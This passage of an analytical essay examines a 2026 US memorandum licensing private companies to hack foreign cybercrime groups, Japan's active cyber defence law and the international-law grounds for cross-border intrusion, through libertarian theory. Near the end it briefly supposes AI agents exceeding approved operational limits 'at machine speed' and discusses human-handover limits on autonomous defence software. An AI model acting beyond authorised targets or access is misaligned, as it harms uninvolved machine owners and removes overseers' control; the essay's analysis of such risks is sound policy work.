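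A licensed company can carry out two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, it enters a computer to collect information, without the owner's permission and "with the intent to remain undetected". In a cyber effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys a system or the data on it. The company may therefore wipe a disk if the directors approve.

The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, the American government or American interests. The memorandum excludes a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, but officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that a government merely pays or shelters is therefore still a permitted target. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by Nikita Shah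 and Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates the exclusion when it describes all groups associated with a state as off limits.

The directors must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The published text leaves open whether a more senior official could approve one. A classified annex covers the workflow and the choice of targets.

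If a company discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop, limit what it keeps and tell the centre immediately. The memorandum's examples are accidentally targeting an American, a system in the United States or a system that an American controls. The departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The bond is at the departments' discretion, although some commentators describe it as compulsory.

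Most of the detail depends on operating procedures that the directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The government does not appear to have published the procedures, and the memorandum does not require it to. The first report on the programme is due to two White House officials in February 2027.

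### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that too much cybercrime goes unpursued. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). In the Lawfare article *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, Uren (2026) argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the NSA concentrates on foreign intelligence and the military's Cyber Command on war. According to Uren, this leaves hundreds of groups free to defraud people. Shah and Harding think companies could add speed and scale, and note that contractors have long helped with the government's offensive operations.

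This is a good case for putting more people on the problem, though the government could also hire them. It doesn't show which computers they may enter. Rothbard would ask both a contractor and an FBI agent whether the machine belongs to an aggressor.

When the March strategy appeared, Schneier (2026) called private hacking back "an incredibly dumb idea" in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*. He argued that counterattack is normal in war, but that in peacetime people call it revenge, and anyone accused of a crime deserves a lawyer, a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. The memorandum's requirement that officials approve each operation partly addresses his objection. Robert Graham, who runs Errata Security, says in CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?* that companies "are not willy-nilly hacking back", but he wonders whether law enforcement will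 eventually tell them to stop asking for approval and use their own judgement.

Approval by two officials is also very different from a trial because nobody speaks for the accused. Michael Garcia, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, told CyberScoop that he wanted a court to oversee the programme, as courts do when companies take down criminals' infrastructure. The FBI carried out its PlugX operation under warrants, which supports his position.

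Garcia also worries that pressure to identify attackers quickly will lead a company to hit a foreign government by mistake. At an expert panel described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, Jason Kikta called it "farcical" to expect companies to be better at attribution than the NSA. Uren replies that the intelligence agencies will check targets carefully because they don't want companies to disrupt the agencies' own operations. They probably will, but protecting their operations gives them no particular reason to notice that a server used by a gang belongs to a clinic.

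Assuming that a group is independent of any state gives companies an incentive "to know as little as possible", according to Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who otherwise favours active defence. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, raises the example of scam centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities have accused politicians there of protecting the centres and profiting from them, and it is unclear at what point the centres would count as state-controlled. Shah and Harding note that distinguishing criminals from states can take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. They suggest that the government give companies a list of permitted targets.

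A list would help companies, but the assumption would still favour striking when the evidence is unclear, whereas Rothbard puts the burden of proof on whoever uses force. However, the assumption concerns only a group's links to a state, and officials still have to establish that the group commits crimes.

Critics also expect foreign governments and criminals to retaliate. Uren considers this fear overblown. He observes that the governments behind the WannaCry and NotPetya worms faced no serious consequences for the enormous damage they did, and that companies can protect their staff with good operational security. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a company with an office and named employees is easier to punish than North Korea or Russia. Companies are particularly afraid of Mexican cartels, which the administration counts as transnational criminal organisations. Shah and Harding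 want the Justice Department to plan for attacks on employees.

The programme's legal basis is uncertain too. It relies on an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the work of law enforcement agencies, and Hardy notes that no court has tested whether the exception covers a private company acting for one. An article from Aspen Digital objects that the president has rebuilt the licence, the rules and the bond of a letter of marque without asking Congress. The programme's defenders can answer that a company under government control is a contractor. That answer is stronger when officials supervise the work closely, and it would fail if Graham's prediction came true.

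Hardy's more practical objection is that the memorandum offers companies no obvious way to earn money. How they are paid also matters ethically, because a company that receives a share of what it seizes has a reason to treat innocent people as criminals and to prefer rich targets. A fixed fee would avoid this but make the programme less attractive to the adventurous firms that Lee's bill was meant for.

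### A target without an attack

The memorandum defines a target by what a group does in general, so no attack has to be under way when the company strikes. As a general rule this fails the timing test, though some operations would pass. A fraud gang that contacts new victims every day is arguably always in the middle of an attack, so shutting down its server would be defence of those victims. Taking stolen cryptocurrency back from the gang would be recovery. Wiping its computers after the gang has stopped operating would be punishment, which the memorandum also permits.

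Unlike the target test, which depends on who owns a machine, the memorandum's limit on targets depends on who is using it. The procedures must ensure that operations target only criminal groups, but these groups use rented servers and hijacked routers as well as their own laptops, and the published text does not distinguish among these machines. The 2017 and 2019 bills, by contrast, barred a victim from entering an intermediary's computer.

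Belonging to a group is also weak evidence of what a person did. A gang's bookkeeper may have joined in its frauds, but its landlord may know nothing about them. The directors would need to establish what the owner of each machine did, which they cannot learn from a file on the group.

The memorandum covers everything from manipulation to destruction without requiring a company to show that a milder measure would fail. Even Lee's bill limits its licence holders to means that are "reasonably necessary". Milder measures are often available. A registrar can withdraw a fraudulent website's address, a bank can freeze an account, and Microsoft has a unit that disrupts criminals' infrastructure through legal action. The directors could ask why none of these would work before they approve an operation. The procedures may already require this, but the memorandum does not.

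The programme's main limit on harm is its ban on death and serious injury, and it is a good one. It matches the rule in *Katko*, and it would stop an operation against a server that the directors knew was running a hospital pump. For lesser harms, the programme does not require a proportionate response. A company could destroy ten years of business records belonging to someone who had defrauded one American of $200, as long as nobody was likely to get hurt.

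### American owners and foreign ones

The memorandum protects American owners much better than foreign ones.

| Stage | American owner | Uninvolved foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | The Justice Department reviews any operation directed at an American and obtains any authorisation the law requires, including a judge's | The same review applies only if the operation raises an issue under American or international law |
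| After an accidental strike | The company must stop, limit what it keeps and report | The same duty applies only if the strike went beyond what the directors approved |
| Notice to the owner | No promise | No promise |
| Compensation | No promise | No promise |

The second row makes the most difference. Suppose the directors approve an operation against a server in Brazil because a gang is using it, and the company then learns that the gang hijacked the server from a dentist. The company has done what the directors told it to, so under the published text it need not stop. If the dentist were an American living in Brazil, the company would have to stop and report as soon as it found out.

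The difference exists because a government has legal duties to its own citizens that it doesn't have to other people. It has no basis in the non-aggression principle, since Rothbard's ban on harming the innocent applies to everyone, and the dentist's claim to his server does not depend on his nationality. A simple correction would extend the duty to stop and report to any machine whose owner turns out to be uninvolved.

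The bond would not help the dentist either. The company forfeits it for breaking its contract, and the memorandum does not direct any of the money to people the company has harmed. Under a final clause, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government or its agents. Such clauses are routine, and the dentist might still have a claim under some other law, but he would first have to learn who had wiped his server. A bond that paid victims of mistakes directly would be a much better way to compensate them.

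### Approval and automation

The programme cannot include a system like MonsterMind because the directors must approve each operation in writing. The memorandum does direct the coordination centre to use automation to "streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", but in context this seems to mean administrative work, such as sorting proposals and checking them against other agencies' operations.

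The number of proposals could weaken the approval. Suppose the programme takes on 300 groups and each requires ten operations a year. The directors would have to approve 3,000 proposals a year, or about twelve every working day. If one AI system writes the proposals and another summarises them, a director might sign without looking at any evidence about who owns the machines, and the signature would still satisfy the memorandum.

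How much an AI agent may decide during an operation depends on what an approved proposal has to contain. A proposal that names three servers and the action to take on each leaves the agent little to decide, while one that covers "the gang's infrastructure" for the next month would let it choose the machines itself. The directors would then be much like Edward Briney, who decided that his gun would fire but not at whom. The procedures must include templates for identifying targets, and these could prevent this by requiring a list of machines with evidence of who owns each one. Gangs change servers often, and a company would have to return for approval each time. That delay is a real drawback, but evidence about the old server doesn't show who owns the new one.

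Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*, a law firm's alert, warns that AI agents may exceed the approved limits and cost a company its bond "at machine speed". The duty to stop gives little protection because it begins only when the company discovers the excess, and an agent can damage many machines before anyone reads its log. A company could reduce the risk by restricting the agent's network access to the approved addresses.

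### Force that nobody has explained

An outside observer cannot tell one of these operations from a crime. The server's owner sees a stranger enter without permission and copy or delete files. Libertarians debated this kind of situation in the Journal of Libertarian Studies in 1979, while discussing how a victim could get justice in a society without a state.

George H. Smith's *Justice Entrepreneurship In a Free Market* begins with Crusoe stealing Friday's coconuts on their island. Friday, who is certain Crusoe did it, may take them back by force. Smith then adds a newcomer who did not see the theft. If Friday breaks into Crusoe's hut without explaining himself and Crusoe shouts for help, the newcomer will reasonably take Friday for the robber. Smith holds that the newcomer may use force to stop Friday, and that Friday cannot claim compensation for his injuries even though he was in the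 right.

Smith calls this rule the presumption of invasion. Anyone whom others see starting violence counts as the aggressor until there is evidence that he isn't. Smith's reason is that onlookers can't tell robbery from the recovery of stolen property just by watching, and they would always arrive too late if they had to research property titles before helping. The person using force knows why he is using it and can say so. Smith concludes that a victim like Friday who wants his property back needs a public trial to keep other people from attacking him. He denies that Crusoe has any special right to one.

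Robert Formaini, in *George Smith's Justice*, argues that this lets onlookers off too easily. He imagines a swimmer who sees a tall man in a red jacket steal his gold watch from the beach. An hour later the swimmer finds a man of similar height with a red jacket and an identical watch, and tries to take the watch from him. A passer-by joins in. Formaini works through twenty combinations of who is guilty and who gets hurt, and finds that under Smith's rule the swimmer loses ten of the lawsuits, the thief loses only two, and the other eight are unclear. He would make each person answer for the harm he causes, so an onlooker who guesses wrong would have to pay. Victims could hold a thief they catch in the act, but once he has got away they would have to go to court instead of recovering their property by force.

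In *Justice Entrepreneurship Revisited*, his reply to critics, Smith denies that he lets liability disappear. Someone always has to pay for a mistaken intervention, and in his view it should be the person whose behaviour caused the mistake. He likens a prankster who points a toy gun at a stranger to a man who says "yes" but means "no" when his neighbour asks to borrow his bicycle, then accuses the neighbour of stealing it. Smith also asks where Formaini's court would get its power to enforce a judgment. Libertarians hold that institutions have only the rights that individuals give them, so a court may not use force to recover a victim's losses if no victim may do so himself.

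Smith's last point is convincing, but Formaini's swimmer illustrates the problem of attribution on a network well. Like the red jacket and the watch, a familiar piece of malware and a known address are enough to raise suspicion but not to justify using force against someone. Formaini's rule would also severely limit the programme. A company could interrupt a fraud in progress, but it would need a judgment before trying to recover the money.

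Under Smith's rule, a hosting company that finds a licensed American intruder on its server may treat him as a burglar and throw him out, and he has no grounds for complaint. The rule does not allow the host to strike the address the intrusion came from, because the host sees only that address, while Smith's passer-by can see who is using force. Smith adds in a note that an onlooker who intervenes recklessly remains liable, and an automatic defender that struck back without checking would surely be reckless.

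The programme falls well short of the public procedure Smith wanted, which includes public access, careful records, a burden of proof on the accuser and guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The memorandum requires written approvals and reports but keeps them inside the government, and it defines surveillance operations partly by the intent that they go unnoticed. The registry in Lee's bill would be a modest improvement because a hosting company could check whether a customer was listed, but the company still could not tell whether an intruder on its server held a licence.

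Smith's reply also applies to money that companies might recover. He thinks anyone may defend a person from an attack, even if that person is a pacifist who would rather nobody did, because the rescuer violates none of the attacker's rights. But if someone steals the pacifist's wallet, it still belongs to the pacifist, so only he can decide whether anyone may retake it. A company that seizes stolen cryptocurrency therefore needs its owners' permission and should return it to them. The memorandum does not mention seized assets. Lee's bill lists returning funds to victims as a purpose, but it lets the president divert up to 15 percent of what a licence holder recovers to pay for bounties.

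Smith's argument has a weakness that matters a great deal online. His victim holds a trial to avoid being attacked by onlookers, so a victim who is hidden or too feared to attack has no reason to hold one. A skilled hacker working for the American government may be both. Nozick's rule that nobody may risk violating another's rights without knowing the relevant facts does not have this weakness, because it applies whether or not anyone is watching.

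The strongest objection to a public procedure is that it would warn the criminals, who could move their money and servers within an hour. This rules out a public hearing beforehand in many cases, but a judge could examine the evidence in private, as one did for PlugX, and the government could publish the decision after the operation. The company could also leave a signed notice on each machine that included the approval's name and where the owner could complain. Blocking needs none of these steps because an onlooker could not mistake it for a burglary.

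## Japan's 2025 law and the rules between states

Japan has also decided to break into servers abroad, but it leaves the work to police officers and soldiers. On 16 May 2025 its parliament, the Diet, passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. One requires operators of essential infrastructure to report intrusions and lets the government analyse some internet traffic. The other lets officials enter a computer used in an attack and neutralise it. Most attacks on Japan come from abroad, so the government also needed a justification under international law, which limits when one state may act against another.

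### Who may enter a server

The National Cybersecurity Office's official summary, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), describes how an operation would work. An officer logs in to the server remotely, for example by exploiting a flaw in it. A hijacked server probably has a way in, because the attacker needed one and may not have closed it. The officer then looks for the attack program and stops or deletes it, or changes the settings to lock the attacker out.

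Only officers named by the head of the National Police Agency may do this. They must have noticed an attack, or traffic they suspect is part of one, and the need must be urgent because inaction would risk serious harm to someone's life, body or property. They can deal with the problem themselves or order the server's administrator to do so. Unless they have good reason to think the server is in Japan, the officers must belong to the national agency and consult the foreign minister first.

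The prime minister can order the armed forces to join the police when a highly organised attacker abroad targets important computers, such as those of the government or a power company. The forces must have skills or information essential to the operation, and the commission that oversees the police must request their help or agree to it. Soldiers may also protect their own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

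An independent committee of five must approve each operation in advance. If there is no time to ask, the officers may act first and notify the committee promptly afterwards. Even then, they must still consult the foreign minister and act under their chief's direction. Software that struck a foreign server within a second of an alert could not meet those conditions.

Ministers are also involved earlier. Under the National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the council discusses a policy for dealing with an attacker's whole campaign before anyone acts on servers abroad. The guidelines also refer to a legal duty to notify the machine's administrator, whereas the American memorandum contains no promise to notify owners.

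The law does worst on the target test. The National Cybersecurity Office notes that attackers work through relay machines, so the police will often enter an uninvolved owner's computer. The law targets machines based on their role in an attack, regardless of who owns them.

It does better on timing. *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi 2025), a commentary from the defence ministry's research institute, quotes the government's example of an urgent case, in which malware on an internet-connected device has not attacked anyone yet but regularly contacts its control server and could attack whenever its operator chooses. Rothbard would probably find an overt act here, since somebody has already broken into the device, but suspicious traffic alone would not be enough for him.

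Officials also told the Diet that the police would take only the minimum necessary measures, which they did not expect to damage a server or seriously affect its normal functions. Yamaguchi recommends testing each measure beforehand, as the FBI did before it removed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, from American routers in 2024. The FBI tried its commands on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models, and restarting a router removed the FBI's block against reinfection. But the FBI targeted only routers inside the United States, so the operation is a better guide to technique than to the legality of acting abroad.

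### The powers in late 2026

The powers to enter servers took effect on 1 October 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026) reports that the oversight committee had existed since April. A senior government figure told TV Asahi that the new powers were comparable to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始*, 2026). That comparison fits poorly with the minimal measures officials had described to the Diet.

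The government's new powers to collect communications data do not start until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Software will pick out technical data linked to attacks, such as IP addresses and commands, and immediately delete the rest before anyone reads it. The committee must approve any collection that the network's user has not agreed to. These limits partly answer Snowden's objection to MonsterMind, but critics still fear that the collection will violate the secrecy of communications, which Japan's constitution protects.

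The first public request to use the powers came within weeks. In October attackers got into a cloud service run by GMO Internet, a Japanese hosting company, and made unauthorised trades in customers' currency accounts. Kojima (2026) reports in *高市首相、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を指示* that GMO asked the government to apply active cyber defence. On 6 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told officials to consider amending the law so that the government could also analyse suspicious traffic to private companies.

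It is not clear whether the police have used the law to enter a server yet. The public should eventually learn how often they do, because the committee must tell the Diet how many operations it was asked to approve, how many it approved and how many it was told about only afterwards.

### Self-defence against an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, that most states judge a cyberattack by its scale and effects. Under this test, a cyberattack is an armed attack if it does the kind of damage a serious conventional attack would do. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and kills people.

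Hardly any real cyber operation comes close to being an armed attack. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and lawyers generally consider it a use of force. It may still not have been an armed attack, since most states reserve that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States, however, treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

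A state may also act just before an attack if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This traditional standard is about as strict as Rothbard's requirement of a direct threat. Australia's version allows a state to act when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. In 2002 the United States proposed extending the standard to more distant threats, but most other states rejected the proposal.

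Force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers usually judge proportionality by what it takes to end the attack, so a state may do more damage than it has suffered if nothing less would stop the attacker. It may also answer a cyberattack with conventional weapons. Japan's new law is meant for attacks that fall short of the threshold for self-defence, so the government needs a different justification for entering servers abroad.

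### Countermeasures against a state that did wrong

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, but that a state may take temporarily against another state that has wronged it, to make that state meet its obligations. Proportion means something different here. The response must be in keeping with the injury, so a state whose tax website was offline for an afternoon could not shut down another country's banks, even if nothing milder would work.

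A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong. Suppose malware that appears to come from Russian military intelligence disables a Japanese port's computers, and Japan responds by disabling a Russian government server. If the real attacker was a criminal gang that had copied Russian code, Russia did nothing to justify the response, and Japan has wronged it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drew up the rules on state responsibility, holds that a state taking countermeasures bears the risk of misjudging the situation. Rothbard's rule about honest mistakes is just as strict.

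Olympic Destroyer shows how easily this could happen, since its creators forged evidence against North Korea. Russia might then take its own countermeasures, and the two states would be in the same position as two automatic defenders that each detect a real attack from the other.

Correctly identifying the attacker may still not be enough, because a criminal gang's attack is not a breach of international law by the country it operates from unless that country supports the gang. Some governments argue that states also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to act against attacks they know are coming from their territory. Under this duty, a state that ignored repeated warnings about a gang's servers would be responsible for its own failure to act. But states have not agreed on whether the duty applies to cyber operations, or how much it requires.

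Timing is also a problem, because countermeasures respond to a wrong that has already happened, and Japan wants to act before the damage. Yamaguchi suggests that Japan could either treat the planting of malware as a wrong in itself or rely on an earlier wrong for which the same state has not yet made amends. The second suggestion seems risky, since a state with many old grievances would nearly always have an excuse to act.

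### Necessity when the attacker is unknown

Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. States have traditionally used it for emergencies such as oil spills. Necessity does not require anyone to have done wrong, so a state may be able to plead it without knowing who is attacking. If malware on servers in Brazil is about to cut off Tokyo's electricity, Japan could act against those servers before finding out who put the malware there.

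The conditions for the plea are strict. The Netherlands says that mere inconvenience is not enough, and gives a complete loss of internet access and a severe shock to the financial markets as examples of serious enough harm. Germany and the Czech Republic accept that losing critical infrastructure could qualify even if nothing is physically damaged. The harm need not have happened yet, but finding malware in a power station is probably not enough if nobody knows what it would do or when. A state also cannot use the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, for example by leaving a well-known flaw unpatched.

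The response must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, a condition that introduces proportionality. For example, Japan could not protect Tokyo's electricity supply by cutting off São Paulo's.

In 2024 the Japanese government's expert panel concluded that necessity would be easier to use in practice than countermeasures, because a state invoking it doesn't have to prove an earlier wrong. But Yamaguchi expects a state to struggle to prove that it had no other way, since Japan, for example, might have been able to block the traffic, patch its systems or ask foreign police for help. He advises planning these milder steps in advance, so that officials can later show why they weren't enough. He also warns that a decision that was reasonable at the time may look unnecessary in hindsight.

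| Ground | What must have happened | Must the state know who is responsible? | What proportion means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack, or one about to begin | Yes | No more force than ending the attack requires |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by the state that suffers the response | Yes | Harm in keeping with the injury |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | No serious harm to another state's essential interests |

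Japanese law lets the police act in cases where a plea of necessity under international law would probably fail. The domestic standard includes serious harm to property, which might cover the losses of GMO's customers. But those customers' accounts would be hard to call an essential interest of Japan unless the fraud threatened the wider financial system. The foreign minister is supposed to catch such cases, so it matters that the police cannot skip consulting the minister.

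### Whether a gentle intrusion needs an excuse

Some governments would argue that Japan needs none of these justifications, because deleting malware from a server does not violate any state's sovereignty. Germany and Canada hold that an operation with negligible effects does not violate sovereignty. New Zealand also accepts some unauthorised intrusions. The British government goes further and denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. In its view, an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on force or the ban on coercing a state in matters it may decide for itself.

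France and Iran have suggested that any unauthorised entry into their systems would violate their sovereignty. China also counts unauthorised entry into networks on its territory as a violation, and in 2024 the African Union rejected the idea that harmless intrusions are exempt. A Japanese officer who deleted a single file from a server in an African country could have acted lawfully in Germany's view but unlawfully in the view of the country where the server is. Japan has said that disabling critical infrastructure can violate sovereignty, which suggests that it also considers effects.

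If a government argues that limited intrusions, such as entering a foreign server and deleting a program, do not breach international law, then foreign spies who quietly enter a Japanese server may not have breached it either. Japan would then have no breach to answer with a countermeasure. The strict view, that such intrusions are breaches, gives victims more grounds to respond, but it also makes nearly every response abroad a breach that needs a legal justification.

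Sovereignty belongs to a state and property to a person, so even if Brazil's government let Japanese police enter a dentist's server in São Paulo, Rothbard would still require the dentist's permission. If the dentist agreed but the government did not, Rothbard would have no objection, but Brazil could still complain of a breach of its sovereignty.

### What an automatic counterstrike would have to judge

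Lawyers have written much more about autonomous weapons than about autonomous cyber operations. One exception Haataja cites is *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a 2021 volume that Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga edited for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Haataja treats an autonomous system as a tool of the state that uses it. Such systems raise few new legal questions, because legality depends mostly on an operation's effects, but they make violations more likely.

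Automatic blocking is the easy case because a firewall that drops hostile traffic from abroad has no effect on another state's territory, and a state may run its own network as it likes. Block's reasoning about the lawn is similar.

Haataja imagines a system called Chaos that protects state A. It is loosely based on Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 American contest in which machines patched their own flaws and exploited each other's. If Chaos can't block an attack from state B, it traces the source and disrupts the computers used in the attack. Few states would object to the tracing, which counts as espionage, but the disruption could violate B's sovereignty, and causing serious physical damage would probably be an unlawful use of force.

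Self-defence could justify that force, but Chaos would have to make several judgements correctly:

- State B carried out the attack, both as a matter of fact and under the legal rules on attribution.
- The death, injury and destruction it caused, including effects outside the network, amount to an armed attack.
- Neither blocking nor peaceful means such as negotiation would end it.
- The force Chaos is about to use is proportionate.

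Engineers could program some of this, such as a check on whether blocking has worked. But Haataja argues that deciding what counts as an armed attack also depends on politics and strategy, which code cannot capture. Acting before an attack is even harder. If Chaos finds a hidden way into A's power grid during a diplomatic crisis, it would have to estimate what B intends and how soon B will act. Force abroad would also be very hard to justify because Chaos could delete the malware from A's own system instead.

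An attack planned in advance is easier to keep lawful than an automatic counterstrike, because its planners usually know the target and can test the effects beforehand. An automatic counterstrike first encounters its target when it strikes. If Chaos causes unintended damage, A may still be responsible, since neither the ban on force nor the rule on sovereignty depends on intent. The ban on coercion does require intent, so a pure accident would not break it.

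Haataja doesn't discuss countermeasures or necessity, which matter more for ordinary attacks. A system relying on countermeasures would still have to identify the responsible state and decide whether that state had broken international law, which governments dispute. A system relying on necessity wouldn't have to identify the attacker, but it would have to judge whether an essential national interest was in grave danger, whether anything else would work and how badly the response might hurt another country. Data from a network sensor can't settle any of these questions, and officials who could settle them would need more than a second to do so.

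Haataja proposes rigorous testing and limits on where such software can spread and how long it runs, rather than a ban. These measures would reduce accidental damage but would not help the system decide whether it may strike.

### Limits that engineers set in advance

Power grids provide the best argument for letting software act alone, because an operator may have only milliseconds to isolate a compromised substation before the failure spreads. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a July paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, proposes four principles for such systems.

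First, the operator must define what the software may do without approval. This "autonomy envelope" lists permitted actions, such as isolating part of a network, and equipment that the software must never alter, such as the safety controls of a power station. It also sets time limits and a safe state to fall back on if something goes wrong.

Under the second principle, the software must hand over to a person if it has been acting for too long, its confidence is too low, the risk is too high, or the effects on outsiders are too great. While it waits for an answer, it can switch to a mode with fewer powers.

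The third principle is that outsiders must be able to audit the system's decisions. The operator keeps tamper-resistant logs that record, for each event, the software's assessment, its action, the model version and the rules it was following. The fourth is that operators in different countries must coordinate, for example by warning neighbours and agreeing beforehand on what their systems may do automatically.

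The paper's examples are isolation, rerouting, blocking and deception, and it does not discuss counterstrikes. But its second principle would stop most automatic hacking back, because one trigger for human intervention is any action that affects a network someone else controls, and entering a stranger's server always does. The software could still lock accounts and filter traffic by itself.

The principles are harder to apply to the substation. Isolating it could disrupt a neighbouring country's grid, so a person would have to approve it, but waiting for approval could let the failure spread. The operators would have to agree in advance which risk to accept. Less seriously, Yazdinejad and colleagues are inconsistent about deception, which they list both as something the software might do freely and as a reason to call a person. Letting the software act freely seems better when the deception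 is a decoy on the operator's own network.

None of the four principles depends on who started the attack. They could restrain a defender that had wrongly identified its attacker, which the non-aggression principle cannot do by itself, but they do not establish that anyone deserves to be struck.

### States, owners and people who did nothing

Like the non-aggression principle, self-defence and countermeasures tie a response to someone else's wrong, or at least to an attack about to begin. Their two kinds of proportion also have libertarian counterparts. Measuring force by what it takes to end an attack resembles Block's gentleness principle, while measuring it by the injury suffered is closer to Rothbard's proportionality.

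The resemblance weakens when the wrongdoer is a state. A countermeasure against Russia might disable a server owned by a private Russian company, and international law treats this mainly as a matter between the two governments. For Rothbard, the company is an innocent owner, whatever its government has done. He would also reject a general duty of due diligence, because someone who fails to stop another person's attack has not initiated force.

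Necessity departs furthest from the non-aggression principle because it permits harm to people who did nothing wrong, which Rothbard's rule forbids. Block's argument about human shields is closer to necessity, but it depends on who became a victim first rather than on how serious the danger is and what the response would do to the other state. Necessity's test seems more sensible for hijacked computers, since a defender cannot tell when the attacker took over each one.

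A libertarian could still learn from how strictly states limit the plea of necessity. An online shop that would lose a day's sales by disconnecting could not meet the Dutch standard, so it could not use necessity to excuse entering an innocent person's computer. The International Law Commission's rules leave open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must pay for the damage. Payment would not satisfy Rothbard, but the dentist would at least not have to bear the cost of damage done to protect Tokyo's electricity supply.
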